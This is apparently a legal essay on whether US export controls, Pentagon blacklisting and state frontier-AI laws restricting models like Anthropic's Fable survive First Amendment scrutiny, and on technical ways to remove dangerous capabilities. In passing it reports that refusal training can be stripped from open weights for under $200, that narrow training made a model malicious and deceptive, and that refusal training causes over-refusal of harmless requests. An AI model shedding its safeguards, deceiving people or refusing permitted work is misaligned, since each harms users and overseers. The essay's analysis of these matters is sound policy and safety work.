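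The threat of a ban gives officials bargaining power, so a company's later agreement to add filters is not purely a private choice. If a court found that Commerce had demanded particular refusals as a condition of release, it could review that demand as a restriction in its own right. The government could fairly easily defend requiring a filter against working attack code, but it would have more trouble defending a demand about how a model discusses the president.

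### Prior restraint, the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

The digital rights group EFF compares the June controls to the encryption rules of the 1990s and calls export controls "especially suspect" when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. A challenger would have to show that the First Amendment applies to a hosted model, but she would not need to prove that weights are speech, because users receive text from Fable. She could then argue that requiring a license to answer certain people is a prior restraint.

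The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration asked courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, which described how the government had entered and widened the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the government had not met the heavy burden that a prior restraint requires. Justice Brennan would have allowed one only if the government proved that publication would cause an event comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Justices White and Marshall stressed that Congress had declined to give the president the power he was claiming.

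Both points would help someone challenging the June letter, because Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and Congress had not clearly authorized control over remote access to a model. However, Fable's hacking ability is a more immediate danger than the history at issue in 1971, which covered decisions several years old, so the government could probably offer better evidence than it had then.

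The government would prefer to rely on *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had used public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, barred publication while the case continued. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help another country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than the damage to free speech from wrongly barring it.

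Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case partly because the Atomic Energy Act covered nuclear weapons data and expressly let the government ask a court to stop its release. He also heard from both sides before granting the injunction. In June 2026, by contrast, Commerce had a general export statute, and no judge considered its evidence before Fable went offline. *The Progressive* therefore supports a future law on AI-assisted weapons better than it supports the June letter.

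The Progressive case is also a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper published much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article. The episode also shows that a restraint achieves little once others can work out the secret, which was roughly Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5.

The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it after release, unlike the publisher of a magazine. The government therefore has less need to act before release, because it can respond when it sees a real problem, though a fast attack may do its damage first. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy, which strengthens the argument from irreparable harm.

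### Missing standards and deadlines

The June controls had gaps similar to those that defeated the encryption licenses in *Bernstein*. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so it had no way to know which change would satisfy Commerce. Officials still have 90 days to decide an ordinary export license application or refer it to the president, and the encryption rules had the same weakness.

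Congress also excluded most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can probably still bring a constitutional claim, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring one. But it loses the easier argument that an agency acted without evidence or explanation.

The voluntary framework also relies on a classified test, and nobody outside the process can see how officials choose trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical in which, before an election, an administration gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. Still, the law on licensing is meant to prevent that kind of discretion, whether or not an official abuses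 it.

### The government's best answer

Commerce would probably rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. They treated it as content-neutral because Congress's fear that China could collect data on the app's 170 million American users did not depend on which videos those users watched. They applied intermediate scrutiny, gave weight to the government's judgment about national security, and upheld the law unanimously.

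Commerce could make a similar case about Fable. It wanted to keep a tool for breaking into computers away from foreign governments, and it did not object to any opinion the model expressed. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so many of the people the letter excluded could not bring their own First Amendment claims. Commerce could also attribute the effect on Americans to Anthropic's inability to check nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so it could collect that information.

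If a court accepted that the rule was content-neutral, the government would also face a lighter test for licensing. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), decided three years after *Bernstein*, the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for large gatherings in parks. It held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all the procedures that *Freedman* requires for film censorship. Officials still need adequate standards, and courts must be able to review their decisions. *Thomas* is probably the government's best argument against *Bernstein*, but it doesn't excuse the absence of standards in the Fable case.

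The law upheld in *TikTok* is also easier to defend than the June letter. Congress debated it, specified what it prohibited, gave ByteDance 270 days to sell and named the court that would hear challenges. Anthropic, an American company, had an hour and a half on a Friday evening to comply with the letter. The justices emphasized that their *TikTok* ruling was narrow. Foreign nationals living in the United States have First Amendment rights, as do Americans who want to read what a model writes.

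Under intermediate scrutiny, Commerce would also have to explain why it needed to stop every use of Fable. The filters Anthropic added in July suggest a narrower restriction was workable. The government would argue that it first asked for a fix and Anthropic refused. If Sacks's account is accurate, a court might well accept a pause of a few days while engineers fixed the flaw and a judge heard both sides. An open-ended shutdown would be much harder to justify, particularly if models with similar abilities stayed on sale.

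### Anthropic's suit over the Pentagon blacklisting

Anthropic did sue the government in 2026, but over a dispute that began months before the export controls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Defense agencies used a version of Anthropic's model Claude under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

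The two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

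To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that the government punished it for protected speech. The government can respond that it would have done the same without the speech. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to its models. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining reason was that officials could not trust a company that had criticized them in the press. Lin held that the government could not impose such penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views."

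On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in November.

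The judges disagreed mainly about motive. Lin thought officials were punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought they were responding to a supplier that wouldn't accept their terms. A buyer may take such a refusal into account. Katsas's worry about shutdowns is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms, although a model's training may still lead it to refuse a task.

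Even a complete win for Anthropic would protect its right to take a position on AI, not what its models can do. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor. If Congress banned every model that can break into computers unaided, a developer could not defeat the ban by showing that it had criticized the government.

A retaliation claim would be relevant if officials enforced a rule selectively. The Fable letter gives some grounds for suspicion, because Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Rozenshtein, who reported both facts, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case. However, the reported jailbreak gave Commerce an independent reason to act, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

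*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) suggests that the company could also have relied on *303 Creative*, which protected a website designer from having to create a message she rejected. That argument comes closer to protecting a model's behavior because it treats Claude as Anthropic's expression. It would have been hard to win, because the Pentagon was demanding different contract terms and few people would see a drone's choice of target as its software supplier's opinion.

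### When a request works as an order

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without being subject to a license requirement, so there was no formal order for a judge to set aside. The Supreme Court dealt with informal censorship in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors naming titles it thought unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done in response. The Court held that this was a system of prior restraint without the necessary safeguards.

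In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group in return for leniency on other violations. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. A plaintiff would argue that the request to OpenAI was a threat, because Commerce had shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier and could do the same again. The government would reply that it only asked, under an order that makes cooperation voluntary. There is no public evidence of an explicit threat, and OpenAI described the talks as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government.

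The companies are unlikely to test the point in court, because a developer that sues may wait longer for its next release, and some large developers want government review anyway. Just Security reports that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. Such informal arrangements rarely produce a record that a court can examine.

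### Who could sue

A developer that receives a letter like Anthropic's can clearly sue, because the letter restricts it directly, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. One of its customers did go to court. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on June 23 and called the harm "existential." A customer has to show that the government caused its loss, and Legion's complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, alleged that Anthropic "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences."

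Legion relied on statutes, not the First Amendment. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) lists claims under the export control law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion's closest argument to a free speech claim was that Fable is "informational material," which Congress has exempted from controls under the emergency powers law. The exemption serves free speech values, but Commerce had cited the export control law, which doesn't contain it. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so no judge considered the argument.

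Someone excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview would have had a harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, caused the removal of their posts, or that officials were likely to cause more removals. OpenAI's public statement that it acted at the government's request would provide much of the proof that the government caused the exclusion. The plaintiff would still have to show that the government made a threat and that another exclusion was likely.

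Another obstacle is that both restrictions ended within weeks. Courts can still decide a dispute that is over if it was too short to litigate and is likely to affect the same party again, as the Supreme Court did in 1976 with a judge's order restricting press coverage of a Nebraska murder case. Legion might have argued for the same treatment, since it depends on frontier models and Commerce kept the power to withdraw them. A future customer would benefit from including a First Amendment claim, which a court could probably hear even though Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review.

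## Rules that would remove dangerous abilities from frontier models

The June 2026 export controls limited who could use a model because of what officials believed it could do, but no published rule defined the forbidden ability. States have written laws for frontier models, but none requires a developer to remove an ability. A law that did would raise a dispute over whether a model's weights and answers are speech. It would also depend on technical methods that usually weaken an ability without erasing it.

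### Four duties in the frontier laws

The closest any state legislature came was California's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed four kinds of duty on a developer:

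- *Publish.* It had to post a redacted safety protocol and, from 2026, a redacted annual audit. It also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.
- *Safeguard.* It had to take reasonable care to keep the model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
- *Withhold.* It could not release the model, or use it for more than training and testing, while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
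- *Shut down.* Before training began, it had to be able to halt the training and every copy of the model it controlled.

The safeguard duty resembled a capability rule, but it set a standard of care rather than listing things a model must be unable to do. A developer could have left a model's knowledge of viruses intact if filters and account checks kept the risk reasonable. The shutdown duty would have affected speech only when someone used the switch, which would have stopped all output from the copies it covered. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so for a developer that publishes weights, the duty to withhold mattered most.

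Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which a California Assembly analysis calls "much narrower than its predecessor." According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities and reduces the risk from them. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

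Under SB 53, each company writes its own safeguard duty. If a developer promises to hold back any model that passes a certain test and then releases one anyway, it breaks the law, but the state did not choose the test. This makes the duty easier to defend against a speech claim, because California only holds a company to its own published statement. It also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

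New York made the same retreat by amending a single statute, the RAISE Act. As first passed, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York Legislature, 2025) required "appropriate safeguards" and barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. An amendment replaced those duties with a framework like California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

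New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps one condition on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statute lists names, addresses, owners and contacts as the required items, so officials do not have to judge the model. But even an automatic permit can violate the First Amendment. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's permit rule for door-to-door canvassers, although the village gave a permit to anyone who filled in the form. The justices were mainly protecting religious and political speakers, often anonymous ones, so a billion-dollar company would have a weaker claim.

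In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to go further and adopt the duties in New York's first version (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). A 2025 federal bill would have gone further still by banning the deployment of a covered model, including open release of its weights, unless the developer took part in government testing. Violators would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes another proposal, which would require large developers to address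 and disclose catastrophic risks but would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

Nobody appears to have brought a free speech challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. The most likely target of one is the risk assessment. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a California law requiring online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. The judges objected that businesses had to "opine" on those risks and reduce them. A developer could make the same objection to summarizing catastrophic risk. California would answer that a company applies its own thresholds under SB 53, and that the chance of a model helping to build a weapon is a more technical matter than whether an article might upset a child.

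The only lawsuit aimed directly at frontier development comes from groups that want much stricter limits. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to freeze frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*). Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, emphasizes bioweapons and cyberattacks in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). If a judge seriously considered such an order, the companies could call it a prior restraint on both their research and their products.

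### Are weights speech?

A law against releasing a dangerous model's weights would regulate distribution, and its defenders would want courts to find that the First Amendment does not apply at all. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare essay that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. He reasoned that people use weights to make a machine do something rather than read them, although a particular release might still be expressive.

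Mark and Scher, who also argue that free speech law should not protect model weights, compare a model to a skyscraper. An architect's plans communicate ideas to engineers and masons, but that does not give the architect a free speech right to leave out the fire exits.

Mark and Scher's argument is weakest where they infer from "nobody reads the weights" that a ban on weights leaves speech alone. Nobody reads a printing press either, but a ban on presses would burden newspapers. They acknowledge that a model's function is itself expressive. Their argument shows that weights are not a message from the developer, but users could still object that they have lost a means of writing and learning.

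The opposite argument is that releasing a model is publication, because the developer posts a file for anyone to download. Its weak point is the assumption that posting a file makes its contents expressive, which the Third Circuit rejected for gun files.

The law is clearer about research papers. Mark and Scher consider a system for classifying AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research, and conclude that enforcing it would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, and in 2025 they thought the government lacked the evidence to do so. The government could therefore more easily stop a developer from posting weights than stop a scientist from explaining how to train them. Restricting the distribution of weights might only delay the spread of an ability, because other developers can read the published research.

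Rozenshtein notes that the Biden administration briefly put model weights on the export control list and that President Trump rescinded the rule. No court ruled on whether the First Amendment limits such a control.

### Are a model's answers speech, and whose?

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment usually protects what a chatbot writes. They relied on the rights of the developer, the reader, and the user who writes with the model's help.

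The developer's claim is the one xAI made about Grok, that training a model is a series of editorial choices. The weakest part of this claim is the link between those choices and a particular answer. A company that trains a model to be polite has expressed something about politeness, but it has not decided what the model will write about the flu. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a system built to produce almost any text does not communicate its maker's message when it produces a particular piece of text. By Mark and Scher's account, he also argues that courts protect corporations because they consist of people with rights, and that a model does not consist of people.

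The reader's claim, which xAI also raised against Colorado's law, avoids that problem. Volokh notes that readers have a right to the words of dead people and foreign propagandists. But those authors were human and meant something by what they wrote. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and readers have no right to receive it. Mark and Scher similarly argue that hearing a tree fall in a forest does not make the crash speech.

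That reply is neat, but it could also allow political censorship. If a chatbot's answers are not protected as speech, a state could try to forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. Readers would have no objection under this theory, though the harm to them would be much the same as if the state had censored a newspaper. Defenders of the reply would need some other principle to stop such a law, and a judge worried about this may prefer to protect readers from the start.

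Users who write with a model have the most conventional free speech claim. A candidate who uses one to draft a speech is still giving a speech. Mark and Scher compare this to a person who spends money to spread an opinion. The difficulty is that users have less control over an AI agent than a painter has over a brush, since the agent may write and post things they never imagined. Mark and Scher note that burning a flag can be speech, but not if someone drops it into a fire by accident. They still doubt that a court would treat users' text as unintended.

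Someone who asks a model how to grow a virus wants to read the answer, so the reader's claim matters most for dangerous information. Judge Conway accepted a version of that claim in the Character.AI case. There may be no reader when a model breaks into a network by itself, which is another reason a rule against such attacks is easier to defend than a rule against explanations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both "expert-level assistance" with weapons and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

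### How developers reduce an ability

A developer can limit a model's dangerous abilities at several points between collecting training data and sending an answer. Each method removes something different, which matters to a judge deciding whether a rule burdens more speech than necessary.

Developers can act earliest by filtering the training data, using software to find and remove text such as instructions for enhancing viruses before the model learns from it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing biology, through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated skills, but the models could still use dangerous information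 supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Anthropic reported a more modest result the same year, when its filtering reduced a model's lead over random guessing on questions about weapons by a third.

It is hard to remove a dangerous ability from larger models when it overlaps with a useful one. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. The filtering therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking presumably depends largely on programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

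Unlearning changes a model after training so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. Nathaniel Li and colleagues, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), reduced one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 64 percent to 31 percent, when guessing would give 25 percent. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only a point, but its score on ordinary virology, which students and doctors also need, fell further. Later that year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous knowledge.

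Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. It is inexpensive, but it makes models refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The modified model refused about 1 percent of harmful requests.

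Output filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model writes. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, such filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computing. Filters work only while the developer runs the model, but unlike the other methods, they let the developer turn them off for a vetted vaccine laboratory and leave them on for everyone else.

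### What the methods mean for narrow tailoring

A law that required every developer to filter its training data would be hard to justify for hosted models, because it would deny virologists answers that an output filter could allow them. But output filters offer no protection for published weights, and data filtering best resists later tampering. A legislature would do better to set the goal and require reasonable measures, so each developer can choose the method that restricts lawful users least.

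Under strict scrutiny, a state also has to show that its rule helps. Moonshot's result would be awkward for the state, because a judge could ask why the public should lose lawful security research for a drop of 9.5 points. The state could answer that its remedy need not be perfect. Mark and Scher cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a narrowly tailored rule need not be "perfectly tailored." That argument is stronger if the rule makes a serious attack noticeably harder than if it lowers a test score.

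Side effects are harder to measure. Mark and Scher describe research by Jan Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Other work suggests that safety training can shift a model's political slant. A developer could therefore argue that a rule about weapons changes its model's opinions. Mark and Scher reply that such a rule aims to prevent crime, unlike the training that makes China's DeepSeek R1 refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square. That distinction in purpose is sound, but a judge would still want evidence comparing the model's answers on other subjects before and after the training.

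Mark and Scher suggest that lawmakers copy the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Companies already use these categories, which would help show that a rule based on them is workable. But the companies can rewrite their policies whenever they like, while a statute would need a fixed definition that judges and rival developers could both apply.

### One example: help with making a pathogen

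Suppose Congress wants to stop AI models from helping people make a virus or bacterium that could kill thousands. It could write any of these rules:

- *Capability.* A developer must take reasonable measures so that its model does not give expert-level help in making such a pathogen.
- *Distribution.* Nobody may release a model or its weights if the model gives such help in a specified test.
- *Use.* Nobody may use a model to make such a pathogen, or pass on the help it gives, while intending or knowing that someone will use it for a violent crime.

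A challenger would probably begin with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for a speech at a rally that hinted at revenge against the government. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The capability and distribution rules would both fail this test, because a developer does not want anyone to make a pathogen, and growing one takes weeks or months, so the crime is not imminent.

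The government answers that *Brandenburg* concerns persuasion, which gives listeners time to think and other people time to argue back, while instructions help someone who has already decided to commit violence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. Justice John Paul Stevens suggested in 2002 that *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement may not suit speech that teaches, but the full Court has never settled the point. *Rice* is also of limited help to the government because the publisher had agreed, for purposes of the case, that it intended to assist criminals, which an AI developer is unlikely to do.

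*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more useful for defending a capability rule. Federal law forbids giving "material support," including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two such groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Court accepted that the ban restricted speech but upheld it, six to three, because even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence. The government did not have to show that an attack was near.

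The law in *Holder* also distinguished specialized knowledge from general knowledge, which anyone could still teach. A capability rule could do the same by excluding information the public can already find, as SB 1047 and SB 53 do. The exclusion would protect a student asking how a virus spreads. It might also exempt some dangerous help, because a model can collect scattered public facts and correct a user's mistakes. SB 53 partly deals with this by excluding information only if it is public "in a substantially similar form."

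Mark and Scher use *Holder* to defend limits on open release, arguing that a published model would ease the resource constraints on dangerous people. This stretches the case considerably. The Humanitarian Law Project knew which groups it wanted to teach, and the Court said that the law left people free to speak independently of those groups. The Court also declined to suggest that Congress could extend the same ban to support for domestic organizations. A developer that posts weights gives them to everyone at once, and nearly all recipients are harmless. *Holder* would directly support a narrower rule against knowingly giving a designated group access to a powerful model, though the existing ban may already cover that.

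A 1999 federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), forbids teaching or distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. It applies only if the speaker intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular person receiving it means to do so. A chemistry professor who teaches the same information to an ordinary class without that intent or knowledge does not violate the law. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

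The pathogen use rule includes these conditions, so it would very likely survive a challenge. Much of it duplicates existing law, since making a biological weapon is already a federal crime with a possible life sentence. The capability rule can't include the conditions, because a criminal court could not treat a model as knowing its user's plans, and the developer usually knows nothing about the conversation. Section 842(p) might apply to company staff who read a customer's message announcing an attack and kept answering his questions, but it would not apply to a company that released a model knowing only that some stranger might misuse it.

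The capability rule would therefore have to survive First Amendment scrutiny, and probably strict scrutiny, because it singles out answers by their subject. It is more likely to survive than the laws on election deepfakes or romantic chatbots. Preventing a deliberate epidemic is about as compelling as a government interest can be, and a rule limited to expert-level help would leave almost all conversation about biology alone. The government would still have to prove that models provide such help and that the required measures reduce it. A guess about future models might not be enough, even though *Holder* gives officials some room to act on informed predictions.

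The distribution rule's test raises another problem. If the government publishes the questions, developers can train their models to fail them, and the questions themselves may teach something dangerous. If it keeps everything secret, as it does with the hacking test in the June executive order, developers cannot know what the law requires. As a workable compromise, the government could publish the criteria and the passing score, keep the questions confidential and let a judge examine them in private. The government could find some support for the rule in another case Mark and Scher cite, in which an Arizona court refused in 2008 to dismiss charges against an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. But that software did far less than a general-purpose model, so withholding it deprived the public of less.

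### The case for regulating only uses

Many critics would restrict only how models are used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one because the harm depends on context. An email asking someone to click on a link may be a fraud or an invitation to a meeting. The sender knows which it is, so in this view the law should hold the sender responsible.

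Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He complained that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in a risky setting, and that a small specialized model might be more dangerous. Industry groups opposed the first version of New York's law for similar reasons. The AI Alliance Association argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use and would probably stop offering their most advanced models in New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. A third objection is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, which is part of why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency.

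A use rule also fits free speech law well, as section 842(p) shows, and it leaves everyone else with the whole tool.

The main reply is that punishment works only if someone is left to punish and courts can repair the damage. An attacker who expects to die will not fear a prison sentence, and no defendant could pay for an epidemic. Mark and Scher observe that governments tend to regulate after disasters. The United States created its aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and it reformed banking after unemployment had peaked in the Great Recession. Mark and Scher doubt that waiting for a disaster would work for the worst AI failures. Some developers agree. Rozenshtein quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside testers find unacceptably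 dangerous. Amodei also asked for protection against political favoritism.

The reply is persuasive about epidemics, but it does not show that the rule has to apply to the model. A person who wants to make a virus needs equipment, skill and usually DNA from a supplier. Congress could require every supplier to check its orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which would burden no speech. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger would offer this as the less restrictive alternative, and the government would have to explain why it is not enough. The government might show that some suppliers are abroad, or that small machines now let laboratories make DNA themselves.

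Hacking has no comparable checkpoint, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, and the same model can write the attack and carry it out. The argument for restricting the model itself is therefore stronger for autonomous cyberattacks, and the speech claim is weaker. But Moonshot's figures suggest that developers may find this ability especially hard to remove from a model that is good at writing software.
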